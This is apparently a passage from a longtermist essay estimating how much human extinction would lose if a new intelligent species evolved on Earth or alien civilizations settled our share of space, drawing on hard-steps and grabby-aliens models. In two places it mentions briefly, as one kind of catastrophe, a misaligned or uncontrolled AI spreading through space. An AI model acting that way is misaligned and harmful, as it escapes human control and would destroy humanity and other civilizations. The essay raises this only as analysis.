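Estimates of the time left have tended to increase. MacAskill's notes list 100 million years from a 1982 study, 500 million from 1992, and at least 800 million from 2001, when Lenton and von Bloh concluded that heat, rather than a lack of carbon dioxide, might set the limit. Wolf and Toon estimated in 2015 that the climate would stay physically tolerable for humans for about 1.3 billion years. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years for the biosphere,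 or at least for land plants. MacAskill uses 500 million to be cautious, and Ord gave Big Think the same figure for complex life.

A successor that took 200 million years to evolve would fit into all of these except the one from 1982. One that took about 600 million years, the time from the first animals to us, would fit into only some of them.

### What a 90% chance would be worth

If a successor as good as humanity has a 90% chance of evolving, the stake falls from 100 to 10. A tenfold drop can change priorities, even though MacAskill is right that a tenth of an enormous loss is still enormous. As in the earlier case with neighbours, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about a thirty-third as much as raising the chance of a good future by one point.

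But a successor as good as humanity would have to survive its own dangerous technologies. H already allows for the dangers humanity will face after this century, so those should not be counted again for the successor. If humanity gets through this century, it will have survived the period from the invention of nuclear weapons to 2100, while a successor would still have to get through the equivalent period. If its chance of doing so is one half, the expected value of a successor falls from 90 to 45 and the stake rises to 55. If its only danger is a single century with the one in six chance of catastrophe that Ord estimates for this one, the stake is 25.

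Evidence about that survival chance is thin. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while our own species is about 300,000 years old and already able to destroy itself. But humanity is the only example, and it has not gone extinct. If it did destroy itself with its own inventions, that would be a reason to lower estimates of a successor's chances, whereas extinction by an asteroid strike would not.

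A successor would also start late. If it took 200 million years to appear and the Earth had a billion years left, it would lose a fifth of the remaining time on Earth. The delay matters less for a civilization that leaves the Earth. The edge of the reachable universe is now about 16 billion light years away and gets closer by roughly one light year each year, so a delay of 200 million years would put only about 4% of the reachable galaxies out of range.

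In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom allows that a new intelligent species might evolve in the billion years or so that remain, but considers this far from certain, and even less likely if the great apes died out with us. He adds that such a species might lack the qualities we have reason to value, since intelligence is necessary for a good future but does not guarantee one. The last row of the table shows the result if the successor creates only half as much value as humanity would have in the same time.

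| Assumption, added to those above it | Expected value of a successor (pR) | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| No successor | 0 | 100 |
| 90% chance of a successor as good as humanity | 90 | 10 |
| It has an even chance of surviving its own technologies | 45 | 55 |
| It has a fifth less time | 36 | 64 |
| It achieves half as much in that time | 18 | 82 |

Bostrom counts any premature human extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if a successor follows, though he concedes that some theories of value would judge some of these extinctions fairly benign. He uses the term more broadly than this report does, but the difference is mostly about wording, since people can agree on every number in the table and still use the term differently.

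### Whether evolution tends towards intelligence

The table takes the 90% for granted. Whether it is anywhere near right depends on biology, and biologists disagree.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks that intelligence is a convergent trait, meaning one that unrelated lineages evolve independently, like eyes, wings and streamlined bodies. According to Big Think, he argues that physical and biological constraints leave evolution with only a few good solutions, which it reaches repeatedly, and that self-conscious, intelligent life is a likely outcome. His evidence includes crows that use tools, dolphins that solve problems and octopuses that escape from their enclosures. The same article concludes that intelligence is an "overwhelmingly safe bet" to evolve again within 500 million years. Ord, who was interviewed for it, thinks the chance is much smaller than people imagine.

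The article also describes the Aldabra rail, a flightless bird that evolved twice on one atoll in the Indian Ocean. White-throated rails flew there from Madagascar, lost the ability to fly, and died out when the sea covered the atoll. After the water fell, more rails arrived from Madagascar and became flightless too. This offers only limited encouragement that another intelligent species would evolve, because the rails' parent species was still alive in Madagascar, and losing an ability is usually easier than gaining one. Human extinction would leave no parent population from which humans could start again.

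In *Paleontological Tests*, Lineweaver (2007) compares the belief that evolution converges on human-like intelligence to *Planet of the Apes*, in which chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans learn to speak English, farm corn and shoot rifles. The film makes sense only if there is an "intelligence niche" that other species would evolve to fill. Lineweaver finds no sign of this in the fossil record, and notes that the people who expect it are mostly physical scientists. Australia, Madagascar and South America provide a rough test, because each was isolated from other landmasses for tens of millions of years. All three had plenty of mammals, but none produced a native species that came close to building a city.

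Conway Morris and Lineweaver can both be right, because problem solving has evolved many times and the capacity to build a technological civilization has evolved once. The octopus is the best case for convergence, since its last common ancestor with us was probably a tiny marine worm. It shows that a clever animal can evolve from a very simple one. But clever animals have existed for tens of millions of years, and a successor to humans would also need the capacity to build a technological civilization.

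The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar point against Carl Sagan in the 1990s, saying that only one of the roughly 50 billion species that have lived on Earth became intelligent. Sagan answered that many unlikely paths can add up to a likely result. His reply has some force for a successor to humans, because the next billion years could easily bring billions of new species. If each had a 1 in 50 billion chance of becoming intelligent, a successor would be quite possible. But because of the observation selection effect, the true chance could be far lower.

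Selection for intelligence also seems to be patchy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Klotz argues that this is a waste in a stable environment, and that mass extinctions have not favoured clever species, though he grants that birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates in the wild. His main evidence is the long survival of lineages such as sharks and crocodilians. It shows that a lineage can go hundreds of millions of years without any pressure that makes it much smarter. But it does not bear directly on re-evolution, because a trait can spread by helping the animals that have it now, even if it later drives their species extinct.

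### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a way to learn from our single case, starting from a coincidence. Intelligence took more than 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which is of the same order as the Earth's whole habitable lifetime. Carter saw no reason why these two timescales should match, since the pace of evolution depends on mutation and selection, while the Earth's habitable lifetime depends on how fast the Sun burns its fuel.

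He considered three possibilities for the time that intelligence typically takes to evolve on a planet like ours:

- It is much shorter than the planet's lifetime. Then we should have appeared early, and we did not.
- It is about the same as the planet's lifetime. Then two unrelated processes happen to run at the same speed, which would be a surprising coincidence.
- It is much longer than the planet's lifetime. Then most planets never produce observers, but the few that do must produce them before time runs out, and will usually do so late.

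Carter chose the last, relying on the same selection effect. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* notes that our late arrival rules out a typical time for intelligence to evolve that is far shorter than the Earth's lifetime, but not one far longer.

Carter called an evolutionary transition "hard" if it would usually take longer than the time available. Suppose that a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years and that intelligence requires three hard steps, each with an average wait of 100 billion years. Any one of them has about a 5% chance of happening in 5 billion years. The chance that all three happen in the right order is about

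0.05³ / 6 ≈ 1 in 48,000

where the 6 comes from the six orders in which three events can fall, only one of which works. Out of a million such planets, about 21 will have observers. On those 21 the steps will fall, on average, 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75 billion years after the planet became habitable, with 1.25 billion years to spare.

Now make each step a hundred times harder. Only about one planet in 48 billion will succeed. But on that planet the steps will still fall at about 1.25, 2.5 and 3.75 billion years, because an event that is very unlikely to happen in a given period, and does, is about as likely to fall at one moment as at another. The timing therefore carries information about how many hard steps there were and almost none about how hard they were. With n hard steps on a planet that is habitable for a total time T, the average time left at the end is

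T / (n + 1)

When Carter first wrote, scientists expected the Earth to stay habitable for another 4 or 5 billion years, which suggested one or two hard steps. With 1 billion years left out of about 5.2 billion, the formula gives about four. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), settled on five or six, and other researchers have defended numbers from one to twelve. If the Earth has 1.9 billion years left, the formula gives only about two. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) also links a longer future to fewer hard steps, but adds that a single step could still be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare. A longer future would improve a successor's chances by giving it more time and by making it less likely that our own last step was a hard one.

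### What the dates can and cannot rule out

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and asked how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead started with a list of steps and asked what the date of each implies about how hard it was. Their steps are the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus, such as those of plants and animals), sexual reproduction, and intelligence.

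They start from near ignorance about the average wait for each step, which could be anywhere from a few minutes, about as fast as bacteria can divide, to 10¹⁹ years, with every power of ten in between equally likely. They then update on the dates in the fossil record and correct for the selection effect by dividing by the probability that all the steps would finish before the Earth became uninhabitable. The table shows the probability, before and after the update, that intelligence had a better than 1% chance of evolving on Earth in time.

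| Steps included | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

The dates have this effect because they are evidence against only short average waits. A step that took a billion years almost certainly did not have an average wait of a few million years. But it could have had an average wait of a trillion years, or a trillion trillion, and we would see the same dates. After the update, most of the probability is therefore on very long waits.

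This also makes the result sensitive to the longest wait that the model allows. To leave even a 10% probability that intelligence had a better than 10% chance of evolving, someone using the three-step version would have to assume that no step has an average wait of more than about 40 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is unreasonably strict, because if a step needs 40 independent features that each have an even chance of being right, the odds are already about one in a trillion. They also accept that their conclusion fails for anyone who treats their own existence as evidence for theories with more observers.

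All of this concerns a planet that starts with no life, as does an analysis by the astronomer David Kipping. Live Science's *An astronomer calculated that Earth's intelligent life is probably 'rare.'* explains the analysis with a thought experiment in which the Earth starts over from the time when its surface cooled. Life would probably appear again quickly, but intelligence might not appear at all. A successor to humans would have a far better starting point, because life would already exist.

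### Waiting for oxygen

Carter dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he could think of no reason for it to have arrived so late. Mills and colleagues, who include specialists in the Earth's early history, say such reasons are easy to find. For most of its history, the Earth was uninhabitable for humans.

Oxygen is the main example of a condition that may have delayed humans. The atmosphere had almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. Judging by the highest human settlements, people need a little over half of today's level to live permanently, and the air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. Open fires need nearly 88% of today's level, and it is hard to see how anyone could smelt metal without fire. Humans were therefore impossible for the first 91% of the Earth's history. If so, the late arrival of suitable conditions explains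 why humans appeared so late, without any need for hard steps.

Several of these steps seem to have happened only once, which people often take as a sign that they were improbable. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. First, a step may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out and leaving no trace. For example, an amoeba, *Paulinella*, independently acquired photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. If its three known species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this step happened twice. Second, the first lineage to take a step may have prevented others from taking it by filling the niche or changing the planet. The oxygen that living things released, for instance, would now destroy the chemistry that first produced life.

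Both explanations could apply to us. Human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our close relatives, and our species may have driven the others to extinction, though researchers still dispute whether this happened to the Neanderthals. If humans are preventing other species from evolving this kind of intelligence, our extinction would remove that obstacle. But Neanderthals are a weak guide to what chimpanzees or raccoons could become, because they shared a recent ancestor with us that already had a large brain and made tools. None of that ancestor's descendants would be left after we went extinct.

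Mills and colleagues also raise the possibility that an earlier species built an industrial civilization within the last 540 million years. They think the evidence might have vanished by now or might look like the result of natural processes. Discovering such a civilization would raise p, since it would be a second case, but it would lower the chance that a successor survives, because the earlier civilization evidently left nobody on Earth and no settlements that we can see in space.

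Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable rival to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their own model in which the last two steps required enough oxygen and the final one also required vertebrates on land. This made short waits much more likely, but more than 60% of the probability stayed on rates that would give intelligence less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving. That figure depends heavily on the very long waits they allowed at the outset. Together, the two papers suggest that the need for oxygen removes much of the evidence that intelligence was hard to evolve, but provides no evidence that it was easy.

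### Which steps would have to happen again

Human extinction would not return the Earth to its starting point. The table lists the five steps that Mills and colleagues find most often in the literature on hard steps.

| Step | When it happened | Would a successor need it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | At least 3.5 billion years ago | No |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | More than 2.2 billion years ago | No |
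| Eukaryotic cells | At least 1.6 billion years ago | No |
| Animals | About 600 million years ago or earlier | No, if some animals survive |
| Human-level intelligence | Within the last 300,000 years or so | Yes |

The first four steps may have been extremely improbable, but they have already happened on Earth, and surviving species have inherited the results. A species descended from mice, for example, would not need to evolve cells again. The improbability of these steps can explain why we are alone in the Galaxy, but it gives no reason to think that another intelligent species would not evolve here after us.

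This weakens MacAskill's appeal to the lack of any sign of aliens. If we see none mainly because life rarely starts, as Sandberg and colleagues' calculation suggests, we need not suppose that the step from animals to civilization is also hard. Someone can be quite sure that we are alone in the reachable universe and still expect another species on Earth, such as raccoons or parrots, to develop a civilization one day.

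Telescopes that study the atmospheres of distant planets could eventually provide some evidence. If nearly all of these planets turned out to be sterile, the origin of life would probably be the main obstacle, and the absence of alien civilizations would be little evidence against another intelligent species evolving on Earth. If many had as much oxygen as Earth, along with forests and animals, but none had a civilization, the obstacle would probably be the step from animals to civilization. Human extinction would then be more likely to end intelligence on Earth for good.

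The timing does not settle which steps were hard either. If human intelligence was the last hard step, about 1 billion years remain after it, and Carter's formula gives about four hard steps in all. If the origin of animals was the last, about 1.6 billion years remain, and the formula gives about two. Neither total is surprising.

Much therefore depends on how human intelligence evolved, and researchers disagree about parts of that history, such as the origin of language. Some think language developed gradually, as eyes did, with each small improvement helping its owner. Another species could then follow a similar path. Others think it appeared suddenly, when people gained the ability to combine two items into a unit and then combine that unit with others, which allows a sentence to contain another sentence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if this ability required a particular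 set of mutations that were useless on their own, it could take an extremely long time to evolve.

If the gradual view is right and oxygen was the main cause of delay, intelligence took about 400 million years to evolve once the air was suitable. If that is the average wait, the chance of a successor is about 71% in the next 500 million years and 92% in the next billion, close to the 90% that MacAskill considered for the sake of argument. But if the last step was hard, with an average wait of 100 billion years, the chance in the next billion years is about 1%. Our own existence is little evidence for either scenario over the other.

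Someone who finds the two equally plausible should put p at about 46%, assuming a billion years remain. If the successor would certainly be as good as humanity, the stake is 54. If the successor has a 50% chance of surviving its own technologies and has a fifth less time, the stake is about 82.

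## If other civilizations would settle the space we left

A replacement for humanity could also come from another planet. Neighbouring civilizations might settle our part of space long before another species on Earth could evolve to replace us. Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2022 that this possibility undermines the usual case for prioritizing extinction prevention. Maxime Riché's essay *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) develops the idea and examines what people who care about the long-term future should do if others will settle space anyway.

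Tabarrok assumes that future welfare counts as much as present welfare, that the welfare of animals and aliens counts too, and that astronomers have found strong evidence of a civilization on a nearby planet. A civilization so close would suggest that the Galaxy holds billions of them. If humanity destroyed itself, another civilization would settle the space we left. Most of what humanity gained by expanding would otherwise have gone to some other civilization.

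### Killing 99% and killing 100%

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was larger than the difference between the first and second, because only the third also prevents all later generations. Tabarrok replies that if other civilizations would take our place, all three outcomes lead to much the same long-term future, and only the immediate deaths distinguish them. With eight billion people alive, the war that kills 99% would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the war that kills everyone would kill only another 80 million, so the first difference would be larger, reversing Parfit's ordering.

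One reader objected that humanity could create far more value in the solar system alone than exists on Earth today, so even a short wait for the neighbours would lose a great deal of value. At Sagan's steady figure of five billion people per century, if the neighbours took 10,000 years to reach the Earth and settle it, 500 billion people would go unborn in the meantime, more than sixty times the number who die in the first step. Parfit's ordering therefore still holds unless the neighbours arrive almost at once. But Tabarrok is right that the second step becomes much smaller, because the loss is a delay in one small region rather than everything humanity could ever have done. This matters when choosing between preventing extinction and improving the long-term future in some other way.

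Tabarrok also thinks that neighbours should make us more willing to take risks. Bostrom has proposed, as a rule of thumb, that we should maximize the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Suppose a cautious policy guarantees a future worth 60, while a bold one has an even chance of producing a future worth 100 or of killing everyone. In an empty universe the bold policy is worth 50 on average, so caution is better. If neighbours would create 54 in our place, the bold policy is worth 77, more than the cautious one. Our attitude to risk is the same in both cases, but extinction loses less value when neighbours would replace us.

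Tabarrok concludes that technologies such as AI and biotechnology, which might either destroy humanity or greatly enrich it, would look better. Climate change would become a higher priority, because it could do great harm but is unlikely to kill everyone. The calculation leaves out the eight billion people whom the bold policy has a 50% chance of killing. It also fails for any catastrophe that would stop the other civilizations too, as a misaligned AI that spread through space might.

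### A universe that is filling up

The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors propose a model in which expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, even though our sky looks empty. Their paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), starts with a puzzle about when humans appeared.

About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly two thousand times as long. If intelligence requires n hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within a time T is proportional to T<sup>n</sup>. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as the Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Most civilizations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is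 among the earliest 1% of civilizations. Even if no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years, with six hard steps we are in roughly the first tenth.

Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing a deadline for new civilizations to arise. Suppose that some civilizations expand, keep the space they reach, and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Once they have filled all of space, no new ones can arise. Any civilization that sees an empty sky must therefore have arisen early, as we did.

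The model has three parameters, each of which they estimate from something we can observe:

- **How steeply the chance of a new expanding civilization rises with time.** This is the power n. The Earth took about 0.4 billion years to produce life and has about 1.1 billion habitable years left. By Carter's formula, each interval should be about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years, which gives 12.5 steps from the first and 3.9 from the second. They use 6 as a middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.
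- **How soon such civilizations appear.** Humanity has some chance of becoming an expanding civilization within the next ten million years, so they treat today's date as a typical starting date for one. This works even if humanity never expands. You can estimate the gravity of a strange planet from how high you could jump, without jumping.
- **How fast they expand.** In the model, expanding civilizations already hold a third to a half of space by the time a typical new one starts. If they spread slowly, we should see some of their regions, most of them far larger in the sky than the full moon. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first sight of them, so few observers ever see one coming. We see none, which suggests speeds above half that of light.

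With these estimates, expanding civilizations now control 40 to 50% of the universe. If our descendants expand, they will meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies the model uses, the reachable universe contains about 35 billion, so humanity's share would be less than a tenth of 1%. If we were gone, other civilizations would eventually take nearly all of that share.

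Civilizations that stay at home bear on H but not on p, since they would never use our share. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other civilization to have existed in our Galaxy only if fewer than about one in ten thousand expands. Anyone who hopes to find the Galaxy full of quiet civilizations should therefore be pessimistic about humanity's chances of expanding. A similar worry lies behind Shklovskii's later view that intelligence is a dead end, although civilizations might also stay at home by choice.

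### Where the model is weakest

Our early date is puzzling only under the hard-steps model, which Mills and colleagues think may be unnecessary. With few or no hard steps, long-lived planets lose most of their advantage and humanity no longer looks so early, which would remove Hanson's main evidence for a deadline. It would not show that we are alone, since Mills and colleagues also think that evolution may produce creatures like us fairly predictably.

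Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, leaves out hard steps. He asks how often something that copies itself and spreads, such as a self-reproducing probe, would have to start to fill the universe by now, and finds that very rare starts are enough. If the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and the first could have started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one start per million galaxies is enough to fill half of space. Near the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough.

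Our own region could be empty because such starts are even rarer than that, or because we live in one of the gaps that remain. Kipping shows that the choice between these explanations depends on how one treats the fact that we exist. In his model the filled fraction of the universe is

f = 1 − e<sup>−kλ</sup>

where λ is the rate at which expansions start and k depends on their speed and the time available. If civilizations like ours arise in proportion to λ, the number that find themselves in an empty region is proportional to λe<sup>−kλ</sup>. A low λ produces few civilizations, and a high λ leaves little room for them. The number is greatest when kλ = 1, at which point 63% of the universe is full.

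Under the self-indication assumption, one's own existence is evidence for theories with more observers. Someone who accepts this should expect a partly full universe, much like Hanson's, even without any hard steps. Someone who reasons only as if ours were a random pick from the civilizations that actually exist can learn almost nothing from our existence about how full the universe is, because even a nearly full universe has some gaps, and any civilization like ours would have to be in one of them.

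Tristan Cook makes a more technical objection in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by comparing the Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but they argue that humanity is early by comparing it with all civilizations, including those on planets that last far longer. Cook argues that they need to use the same comparison for both. Humanity is not especially early among civilizations on planets like the Earth. If the comparison includes all civilizations, our early date is evidence that long-lived planets are uninhabitable or that there are few hard steps, and neither explanation requires a deadline.

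Using the second comparison consistently, Cook finds about an 85% chance that no expanding civilization will ever appear in the region we could affect. With the self-indication assumption, he becomes almost certain that many will. The 85% figure depends on beliefs about small stars. If Cook starts from the view that planets can very probably stay habitable for hundreds of billions of years, the chance that we are alone falls to about 58%, and if he were certain of this, neighbours would be more likely than not. Hanson and colleagues think it is a mistake to rule out small stars. Planets around these stars have problems such as violent flares, but those problems matter less if life can develop differently than it did on Earth, for instance on worlds covered by ocean.

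Estimating the third parameter depends on our being able to see expanding civilizations. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this, arguing that machines could expand quietly, without conspicuous engineering. Hanson and colleagues allow for something similar. If the regions these civilizations occupy look only slightly different from empty space, they say, we cannot use the sky to estimate speed, but astronomers might find long circular borders between regions. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) argues that the expansion scenario is also in tension with the principle that our part of the universe should be typical, since most regions in the scenario are full and ours is not. It adds that surveys of distant galaxies could in principle test the idea.

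### What Hanson thinks is still at stake

Hanson concludes from his model that the value of the universe does not depend on humans. In his blog post *What Is At Stake?*, he says that two things still depend on us. One is the experience of our descendants before they meet another civilization, a period he puts at a billion years, give or take a factor of ten. The other is our influence on the mix of cultures that forms once many civilizations have met.

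The loss of future lives on Earth is small only compared with the loss of lives elsewhere. Five billion people per century for a billion years comes to 50 quadrillion lives on Earth alone. If other civilizations would eventually do as well with our galaxies as we would, the loss from our extinction is mostly a delay. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, so a billion-year delay would waste a small part of the total time, but it would also waste the light of many brighter stars that burn out sooner.

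Hanson's second item changes the formula. Distant civilizations dropped out of the stake earlier because our fate did not affect them. Neighbours whom we would meet do not drop out, so we need another term:

stake = H − pR + M

Here M is the difference that humanity's presence makes to the value of what others do in their own space. Hanson hopes humanity can make M positive by becoming worth imitating. He says surviving to meet the others would matter little if we then failed to influence them, or if our influence did not improve the mix.

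M could also be negative, because a war between civilizations could destroy resources on both sides, and some might strike first out of fear. But trade could do a great deal of good. Lukas Finnveden, whose estimates come next, imagines a neighbour that experiments on minds without caring whether they suffer. Humanity might pay it to use the equivalent of an anaesthetic. Nobody has a reliable estimate of M, and the calculations below leave it out.

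### Finnveden's estimate

Finnveden asked in 2019 how much of the reachable universe humanity would get, and how much of that share would stay empty without us. He began with ranges for the origin of life and intelligence much like those of Sandberg and colleagues. He then adjusted for the fact that no civilization from another galaxy has reached ours, which practically rules out the theories on which such civilizations are most common. He also applied the self-indication assumption, which favors theories on which they are more common. Together, these adjustments leave most of the probability in a fairly narrow range, where expanding civilizations are about as common as they can be without one probably having reached us already.

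He then simulated the result, using about 100,000 points to represent some 400 billion galaxies. Civilizations appeared at random and spread at 80% of the speed of light, keeping whatever they reached first. On average, humanity got about 5% of its reachable universe. Without humanity, other civilizations would eventually have taken 64% of that 5%, and the other 36% would have stayed empty. The introduction to his essay gives these simulation results as roughly 70% and 30%, which people sometimes quote.

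If humanity's future in an empty universe is worth 100, its future in a universe shared with other civilizations is worth 5. If those civilizations are as good as we are, they would create 3.2 of that 5 in our absence, so averting our extinction is worth 1.8. Nearly all of the drop from 100 to 1.8 comes from our having less space, and the rest comes from the other civilizations' ability to replace us. The next table changes only how good the other civilizations are.

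| Value of others' use of the same space | Value they would create in our share (pR) | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| As good as ours | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Half as good | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 5 |
| As bad as ours is good | −3.2 | 8.2 |

Humanity's share varies widely around the 5% average. In the simulation that uses his median estimate of how common civilizations are, humanity gets only 0.5%, and others would eventually take almost all of it. The average is higher because it includes the chance that civilizations are much rarer. Changing his assumptions about when planets form and how fast civilizations travel moves the share others would take to between roughly 50 and 80%. If humanity's share stayed at 5%, the stake would then be between 1 and 2.5.

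The self-indication assumption matters much more than any of these details. Someone who rejects it and accepts Sandberg and colleagues' view of how rarely life begins should give a lot of weight to the possibility that the space is empty and the stake is 100. Finnveden notes that some decision theories lead to the same practical advice without the assumption. Riché uses one of them, in the series introduced by *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, to estimate that others would recover a share of 84% or more.

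Finnveden thinks that getting only 5% of the space should hardly change what people do, because estimates of the size of the future already differ by tens of orders of magnitude. The smaller share also lowers the value of improving humanity's future by the same factor as the value of preventing extinction. The 36% matters more, because it reduces only the value of preventing extinction. In a universe with no other civilizations, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1, and so is making the future 1% better if humanity survives. With the neighbouring civilizations Finnveden assumes, the first is worth 0.018 and the second 0.05, nearly three times as much.

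That is enough to change the order of two projects that were otherwise about equally good, but not to make extinction unimportant. Riché agreed when a reader suggested that similar values elsewhere would reduce the importance of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most.

### Whether others would do as well

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a 2023 comment in which MacAskill sketched a version of this position. He thought it reasonable to give a 90% chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth after us, to give a 90% chance that aliens would settle the systems we would have settled, and to expect the aliens to create about as much value as we would. If the two chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that neither happens. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who uses the resources of space and what they do with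 them. Ord replied that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the region we can affect, but that neighbours are plausible enough to deserve analysis.

The claim about value is the least certain part of this. One reason to accept it is that there may be moral truths that any careful thinker could discover. Aliens would presumably agree with us that there is no largest prime number, and they might also come to agree that torture is wrong. Another reason is evolutionary. A species that never stopped fighting itself would have trouble crossing interstellar space, so the ones that manage it have probably learned to cooperate.

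Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, doubts that a cooperative species would necessarily be kind to outsiders. It could keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty to a group that excludes everyone else. Human history gives his doubt some support, since well-organized states have often treated foreigners and animals badly.

The opposing view is that our values are partly accidents of human biology and culture. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that this is probably true even of the values we would hold after careful reflection. If so, our descendants are more likely than aliens to share them. Even a modest chance that this view is right is enough to favour a human future, though it may not favour it by much. If there were an 80% chance that aliens would reach the same values as ours and a 20% chance that they would create nothing we care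 about, the stake on Finnveden's figures would rise from 1.8 to 2.4. That is still only half of what it would be if aliens were certain to create nothing we care about.

If our values are accidents, our descendants may lose them too. People today disagree with their ancestors of a thousand years ago about slavery and religion, and in Hanson's model our descendants have about a billion years before they meet another civilization. By then they may have little in common with us. A fair comparison is between the aliens who would settle our galaxies and the humans who would have settled them. Both would have been through a long competition that rewards rapid expansion.

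The evidence about humans is mixed. Anthony DiGiovanni notes that people have extended moral concern from their own tribes to other humans and partly to animals. But he also cites the growth of factory farming, the genocides of the last two centuries, and a human tendency, unusual among primates, to plan attacks. Tomasik thinks humans may be more compassionate than a typical alien species, but he sees a possible bias in this view, since humans prize compassion and another species would probably judge itself by whatever it prizes most.

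Aliens who did not share our values might be indifferent to them rather than cruel. DiGiovanni points out that such beings would create less of what we consider good and also less of what we consider bad. They might fill our galaxies with machines that feel nothing, in which case the stake would be 5. Only neighbours who created a lot of suffering would raise it. By the same reasoning, if humanity's own future were bad, with a value of −5, our survival would do good only if the others would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as we would be in the space they took instead.

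Riché prefers to start by assuming that humanity is typical. *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, a later essay in his series, argues that without information that distinguishes our future civilization from others, we should expect them all to produce similar value. Since we know so little about how a species' early traits affect what it does millions of years later, only strong evidence that humanity is atypical should change our minds.

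This is a sensible starting point, but it is a claim about averages. Two sealed lottery tickets have the same expected value even if one will win a fortune and the other nothing. Similarly, treating humanity as typical does not show that an alien civilization would do roughly what ours would, or how easily we could learn more. Jim Buhler argues in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* (2023) that evolutionary biology could narrow the possibilities, and says that as far as he knows nobody is working on it. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) is more cautious, and says that common assumptions about aliens' motives for expanding and whether advanced minds come to think alike still need better grounding.

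### Influence over one future

In a 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic told Riché that it was implausible to assume human and alien civilizations would have similar value. The critic argued that some possible futures were much better than others, and that the critic could influence where humanity's future went but not where an alien one did. Riché answered that this missed his point, because he was comparing the value we should expect from a civilization with human ancestors and from one with alien ancestors, not anyone's ability to influence them.

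The critic is right that influence matters to a decision, because extinction would remove the only long-term future that people today can do much to improve. Suppose that our efforts would make humanity's future 10% better than Finnveden's neighbours would make theirs. The value of our future would rise from 5 to 5.5, while the neighbours would still create 3.2 in our place. The value of our survival would therefore rise from 1.8 to 2.3, an increase of about 28%.

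But influence alone does not show that our future would be better than theirs. An alien civilization presumably has members who are trying to improve it, and we have no more reason to expect failure from them than from ourselves. If every civilization has such members, our expectations for a typical one should already account for their efforts. The critic needs a further reason to think that human efforts will work unusually well or aim at something better.

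The reply is also a stronger argument for improving the human future than for preventing extinction. If what we can control is humanity's direction, that is a reason to work on improving it, as Riché recommends.

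## If the catastrophe would end more than humanity

The chance that something would replace humanity depends partly on what caused the extinction. The estimates so far have mostly assumed a catastrophe that kills all humans but spares the rest of nature and any civilizations elsewhere. A virus that infected only humans might fit that assumption, but a large asteroid would also kill many other species, and a few imaginable catastrophes would reach far beyond the Earth.

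If nothing could ever replace us, p would be zero whatever the cause, so these differences would not affect the long-term loss. The cause matters more if humanity is more replaceable.

| Catastrophe | What it leaves | Could a successor evolve on Earth? | Could others settle our share of space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pathogen that infects only humans | Every other species | Yes | Yes |
| A nuclear war or impact that kills everyone | Small animals, or perhaps only microbes | Less likely | Yes |
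| An uncontrolled AI that spreads through space | Machines | No | Perhaps not |
| A physics accident that destroys all it reaches | Nothing | No | No |

The second row covers impacts ranging from one that spares mice to one that spares only microbes, after which animals would have to evolve again.

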